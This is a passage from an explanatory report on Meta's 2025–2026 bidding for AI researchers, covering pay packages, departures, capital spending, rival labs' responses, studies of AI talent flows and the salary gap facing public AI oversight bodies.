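Meta also launched Muse, a consumer agent that can send emails, shop online and do other chores with the user's permission. It came out in the US on 8 September and quickly became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store, with more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, Witman reports. Its popularity is weaker evidence about the researchers, since Meta can promote an app to the billions of people who already use its other apps.

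It is uncertain how much credit the recruits of 2025 deserve for Meta's progress. Yu led the team that handled images, sound and video for Muse Spark and made the Muse Image and Muse Video generators released in July 2026. Zhao was chief scientist throughout. But Meta was also spending about twice as much on computing infrastructure and equipment as the year before, and nobody outside the company can separate the effect of better researchers from that of more computers. It seems safe to say that Meta went from a weak competitor to a serious one in about a year, and that it still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026.

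### Who has left since

Ruoming Pang, whom Meta had hired from Apple on a reported package of more than $200 million, left for OpenAI in February 2026 after roughly seven months. Most of the package reportedly depended on how long he stayed, so he presumably gave up the larger part of it, though OpenAI may have compensated him for some of the loss. Pengchuan Zhang, another Meta researcher, went to OpenAI the same month. 智东西 takes these moves as a sign that Zuckerberg's enormous pay packages were losing their appeal.

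Yu announced in August, 14 months after joining Meta, that he was leaving to start a company. He wrote that he wanted to work on something vital to humanity's future that few people were exploring, but didn't say what it was. He had moved from Google DeepMind to OpenAI in 2023 and then to Meta in 2025.

The timing of the pay may matter too. If Yu had one of the front-loaded packages that WIRED described, he left soon after receiving the most generous part. His actual terms are unknown, but Siegler saw this risk in paying people so much up front.

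Tulloch's departure became public on 9 September, the day after Meta launched the Muse agent. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had put off leaving until the launch, which doesn't suggest a bitter split. He didn't tell colleagues where he was going next.

Meta was also still hiring from OpenAI. Luke Metz joined in August and reports to Wang, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). He had left OpenAI in 2024 to help found Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI early in 2026, so this was his third move in about two years. Barret Zoph, another Thinking Machines co-founder who had returned to OpenAI, left for Google the same month. With so many people moving between companies, one person's exit is weak evidence about whether Meta in particular has a bad culture.

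Of the eleven people in Zuckerberg's memo, only Yu is publicly known to have left by early December 2026. 智东西 mentioned only him from that group when it reviewed the departures in August. None of the eleven appears among the exits listed in Press.pl's *Rohit Patel przestał być dyrektorem Meta AI. Od Zuckerberga odchodzą kolejne osoby*, a late-October article about a Meta director who left to found a startup. As many as ten may therefore still be at Meta, which would be good retention for this industry. But this inference rests on a lack of news, and researchers can leave quietly. There is no recent confirmation of where each of the ten works. The same uncertainty applies to the three from Zurich.

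### The cost of the computers

Even the largest of these pay packages is small beside what Meta spends on computing. Meta expects capital expenditures of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly for data centres and their equipment. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, notes that in October Meta raised the bottom of that range from $130 billion. Meta spent $72.2 billion in 2025 and about $28 billion in 2023.

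Meta's capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $380 million a day. At that rate, Meta spends $100 million in a little over six hours. WIRED's reporting would support at most ten packages of $300 million each for OpenAI's staff. Those would total $3 billion over four years, or about eight days of capital spending.

Zuckerberg said on the podcast with Wang that late in 2025, when they were discussing a cheque for "$100 billion or $200 billion", he asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, took Wang aside several times at a gathering of executives in Hawaii to tell him that the next model had to be good and that the financial consequences would be terrible if it wasn't.

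Paying $100 million for a researcher can be a reasonable bet for a company in that position. If a few dozen better researchers made $140 billion of infrastructure 1% more useful, the gain would be worth $1.4 billion, nearly twice what those ten packages would cost in a year.

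## How rivals responded, and what the bidding showed about competition

Less than two weeks after Altman's podcast, OpenAI was promising its researchers better pay. *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mark Chen, its chief research officer, wrote to staff on Slack on 28 June 2025. Eight researchers were leaving for Meta, and he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence* (Kopytoff, 2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp" and looking for "creative ways to recognize and reward top talent".

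Chen also wrote that he would fight to keep everyone, but not "at the price of fairness to others", according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. If OpenAI gave raises only to people with offers from Meta, it would reward those who had taken Zuckerberg's calls and give everyone else a reason to seek an offer. Seven other leaders added their own messages. OpenAI was closing most of its operations for a week to let employees rest, after some had worked up to 80 hours a week, and one leader warned that Meta would use the break to push employees into quick decisions.

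In August, the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5, Altman told staff that the company had been reviewing technical pay "given the movement in the market", according to The Verge's *OpenAI gives some employees a ‘special’ multimillion-dollar bonus*. OpenAI would give a "special one-time award" to researchers and engineers in several teams, including applied engineering, scaling and safety. About 1,000 people qualified, roughly a third of the staff. Top researchers would get mid-single-digit millions of dollars and engineers hundreds of thousands, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*. Ukrainska Pravda's *OpenAI to pay multi-million dollar bonuses to individual employees* adds that OpenAI would pay the awards quarterly over two years, in cash, shares or both, and that the amount depended on a person's job and length of service.

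So people got the award whether or not Meta had called them, which fits Chen's promise about fairness. But it was far smaller than Meta's biggest offers. A researcher who got $5 million over two years would earn an extra $2.5 million a year, a tenth of the $25 million a year from a $100 million package paid over four years. OpenAI was still relying on its people to value their shares highly and, if Bosworth was right, it also made individual counteroffers.

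### OpenAI's stock pay

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) gives the total as 46.2% of the company's revenue. The average for 18 other large tech companies before they went public was about 6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Facebook was at 5.9%, and even Palantir, which was unusually generous, was at 32.6%.

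These numbers agree with OpenAI's audited accounts, which Ed Zitron, a writer critical of the AI industry's finances, obtained and the Financial Times verified. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts revenue at $13.07 billion, and 46.2% of that is about $6 billion, or $1.5 million for each of 4,000 people. OpenAI also paid Microsoft $10.59 billion that year for research and development, which Zitron believes went mostly to training models. Pay is small next to computing if one counts only a few star researchers, but it is a much bigger expense for a company that gives valuable stock to everyone. Unlike the payments to Microsoft, though, stock doesn't use up cash.

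It is hard to say how much of this was due to Meta. Axios' *Zuck's AI moonshot* reports that OpenAI had used very large packages to build its lab, and a rising share price makes the same number of shares look more generous. The changes to vesting are easier to connect to the competition for staff. Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants*, citing the Journal, reports that OpenAI dropped a rule that made new employees wait six months before any of their stock began to vest. Recruits comparing OpenAI with a public company therefore no longer had to worry about leaving after five months with no vested stock.

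### Anthropic's fixed levels

Anthropic took the opposite approach, at least officially. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the *Big Technology Podcast* in late July 2025 that he had told all staff on Slack that the company would not "compromise our compensation principles" when someone got an outside offer, according to *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* (Shibu, 2025). Anthropic assigns each recruit a level and doesn't negotiate it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports his reasoning that if Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dart board and hits your name", you shouldn't earn ten times more than an equally talented colleague. He thought the offers could only really hurt a company if it panicked and treated people unfairly in response.

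Amodei said that many of his employees had turned Meta down, that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", and that Anthropic had lost far fewer people than other labs, though "not for lack of trying" on Meta's part. The memo that launched Meta Superintelligence Labs supports his claim about losses, since only one of its eleven recruits came from Anthropic. But The Decoder had reported a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was not a major target for Meta's recruiters, in which case its low losses are weaker evidence of loyalty.

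Anthropic's rising valuation also made it less expensive to refuse to match Meta's offers. The company was valued at $61.5 billion and was close to raising money at $170 billion, so its employees could expect their shares to be worth nearly three times as much within months. Someone with $10 million in Anthropic stock stood to gain about $17 million on paper, before any dilution, without a counteroffer. A company with a flat share price would have found it much harder to stick to the same principle.

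Apple declined to counter Meta's offer to Ruoming Pang, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Microsoft hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google. Elon Musk's xAI hired over a dozen from Meta, whose offers Musk called "insane".

### What Meta told investors

Meta's investors first heard about the cost on 30 July 2025. Susan Li, the finance chief, said on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that "infrastructure and talent" were the company's top priorities for spending. Meta (2025) expected employee pay to be the second-largest cause of growth in its 2026 expenses, after infrastructure, because it was adding technical staff and would pay its 2025 hires for a full year. Research and development costs had already risen 23% from a year earlier, mostly because of pay and infrastructure. But that quarter ended on the day Zuckerberg announced the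 new division, so the famous recruits can't have contributed much to the increase.

Axios' *Meta shares sink on rising AI costs* (2025) reports that investors were unhappy when Meta warned again in October about the cost of infrastructure and staff. Meta's expenses in the second quarter of 2026 were $42 billion, up 55% from a year earlier. According to AdExchanger, Li named pay as one of the causes, along with data centres, legal costs and $1.2 billion of severance for 8,000 people laid off in May. She said most of the new hires were technical, "particularly AI talent". Meta was cutting thousands of jobs while paying more for a few kinds of specialist. None of these figures separates out spending on the superintelligence recruits, so they can't show what Meta offered anyone.

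### Scarce knowledge

One explanation for such pay is that the researchers were worth it. A lab spends billions of dollars on computers and has to decide what to run on them. Someone who has already trained a leading model knows which methods failed, and much of that knowledge is never published. A lab without that person may spend months and a great deal of computing time learning the same things, which can easily cost more than the researcher's pay.

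Some evidence suggests that AI knowledge moves with workers. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers moving among some 16,000 US companies. They estimated how a company's output depended on its capital, its labour and the AI investments of the companies it had hired from. Companies became more productive when they hired from heavy investors in AI, and the effect was two to three times as large as for ordinary information technology, after allowing for the number of workers. To check that successful companies weren't just attracting better people, they used differences in how strictly US states enforce non-compete agreements, among other methods.

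The benefit was large when workers came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of constant experiment, and small when they came from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues think people at the first kind of company become generalists who know how to make AI work in a real organisation. This would seem to favour hiring from a lab like OpenAI, but the study covers AI workers of every kind and stops before the 2025 offers. It shows that workers take knowledge with them when they move, but not that any one of them is worth $100 million.

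The paper also cites Meta's AI job cuts of October 2025 as a sign that hiring top people doesn't guarantee results, but those cuts spared the most expensive recruits.

### A contest for the same people

Amodei's dartboard remark suggests that, if their colleagues were just as good, the researchers' offers reflected whom Zuckerberg happened to pick more than what those people could do. Training a new researcher takes years, so in the short run the bidding could raise pay and move researchers from OpenAI to Meta without increasing the total number. OpenAI's August awards went to about 1,000 people, most of whom were presumably not about to leave.

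Even so, the labs had reason to keep bidding. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to study AI workers' moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. They built separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. Across the three, the 10% of companies that hired the most took 73% of the AI workers who changed employers in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010.

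The leading companies in AI hiring changed often. Li and colleagues scored each company with PageRank, which gives high scores to companies that attract workers from other high-scoring companies. In the US, only 72.6% of the top tenth for AI workers stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% for other workers. A company can therefore fall behind quickly in hiring AI staff, and one outside the top group has a better chance of entering it than it would in other fields.

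A network position one standard deviation better also went with a company value about 2.3% higher the next year, even among companies with similar numbers of AI workers. This doesn't prove that hiring caused the gain, because investors may just like companies that are growing. Meta was already third in the US network in 2022, behind Amazon and Alphabet, but Llama 4 still disappointed. Attracting AI workers in general is evidently different from having the few dozen people who can train a leading model.

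Only part of the contest was wasteful. Pay is a transfer from shareholders to researchers, so the real losses were in things like interrupted projects and the weeks that executives spent on the phone. Researchers who move can also create value by taking knowledge to a lab that lacked it. Meta's recovery in 2026 gave customers another serious supplier, and the recruits may have helped. Scarcity explains quite well why Meta would pay so much for a few people, but much less well why pay rose for so many who never had an offer.

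### Reasons other than money

Meta was apparently outbidding everyone else but fell well short of hiring everyone it wanted, so money alone did not decide where researchers went. According to Axios, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's "laggard history in generative AI" had made some recruits hesitate. Amodei argued that Meta was trying to buy something that can't be bought, "alignment with the mission", and would end up with the less committed people.

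Zuckerberg also played down the money. He told investors in July 2025 that people were joining because Meta had everything needed to build leading models and deliver them to billions of users. He promised recruits "unparalleled compute", including a computer cluster called Prometheus that would draw more than a gigawatt of power and another, Hyperion, that could grow to five gigawatts. Researchers do care about computing power, because they can't test their ideas without enough chips. But a chief executive also has an incentive to tell shareholders that people came for the computers rather than that he had to overpay them.

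Burleigh gives retention figures that fit the argument about mission. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. But she doesn't say where the figures come from, and they mostly describe the period before Meta's offers. They also don't show whether people stayed because they believed in a company's mission or because they expected its shares to rise.

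Altman's own behaviour suggests that the mission alone wasn't enough to keep staff. He said that missionaries would beat mercenaries, but five weeks later he gave a third of his staff a bonus. Money and other motives can both help explain researchers' choices. People usually want more pay to join a company with a weaker record and an uncertain future, so Meta's offers may have been so large partly because it was unattractive to researchers in the spring of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep most of their researchers for much less.

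### Safety and public bodies

The safety concern about the 2025 offers is the competition they were part of, as there is no evidence that the offers themselves made any AI system less safe. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes this competition as a "race to the bottom". All the labs might prefer to test their models carefully, but one that slows down alone loses customers to the others, so each has a reason to test less carefully. He cites "ever-growing pay packages", including Pang's, as one sign of how fierce the competition is. He proposes changing US antitrust policy so that labs can share safety research and agree on tests without fear of prosecution.

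Felstead makes a legal argument and doesn't measure whether pay affects caution, though it might. Axios points out that the more these companies spend, the bigger the eventual payoff has to be, and a lab under that pressure may want to release its models sooner. But OpenAI's August awards went to safety staff too, so the bidding may also have helped the company keep some of them.

The effect on governments is easier to see. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base salaries for senior technical jobs at public bodies, at the labs' European offices and at METR, a private organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The public bodies included the EU AI Office, which enforces European rules on general-purpose AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government.

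| Employer | Base salary, senior technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–$422,000, with some above $724,000 |

The company figures leave out stock. They also come from the pay sites Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, while the public-sector figures come largely from official pay scales, so the exact gap is uncertain. But even the lowest company salary is more than twice the highest at the AI Office. The British institute's lowest salary is above the AI Office's highest, which suggests that the EU could pay a good deal more without matching the labs.

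Besides pay, Gardhouse and colleagues blame slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities for the AI Office's staffing problems. The office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, and only some of them work on enforcing the rules. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models wanted 200 people to carry out the law, including 100 in the AI safety unit.

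Axios argued in July 2025 that Meta's offers would make government recruiting harder still, because even a "remotely talented" AI specialist could now expect tens of millions of dollars. That is an exaggeration, since Meta offered far less for most AI jobs. But a government can't match those lower salaries either, so the pay gap would exist even if nobody had ever been offered $100 million.

Meta also hired safety specialists, with less success. In June 2026 it took on staff from Virtue AI, a startup that had worked on AI security with OpenAI, Anthropic and the US standards agency NIST. On 2 October, Meta said it was letting them go. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, blamed clashing work styles and said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned", according to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026). He said that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety. Gold took the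 departures as a sign that Meta was still working out its approach to AI safety, but they may not reflect anything beyond a failed hire.
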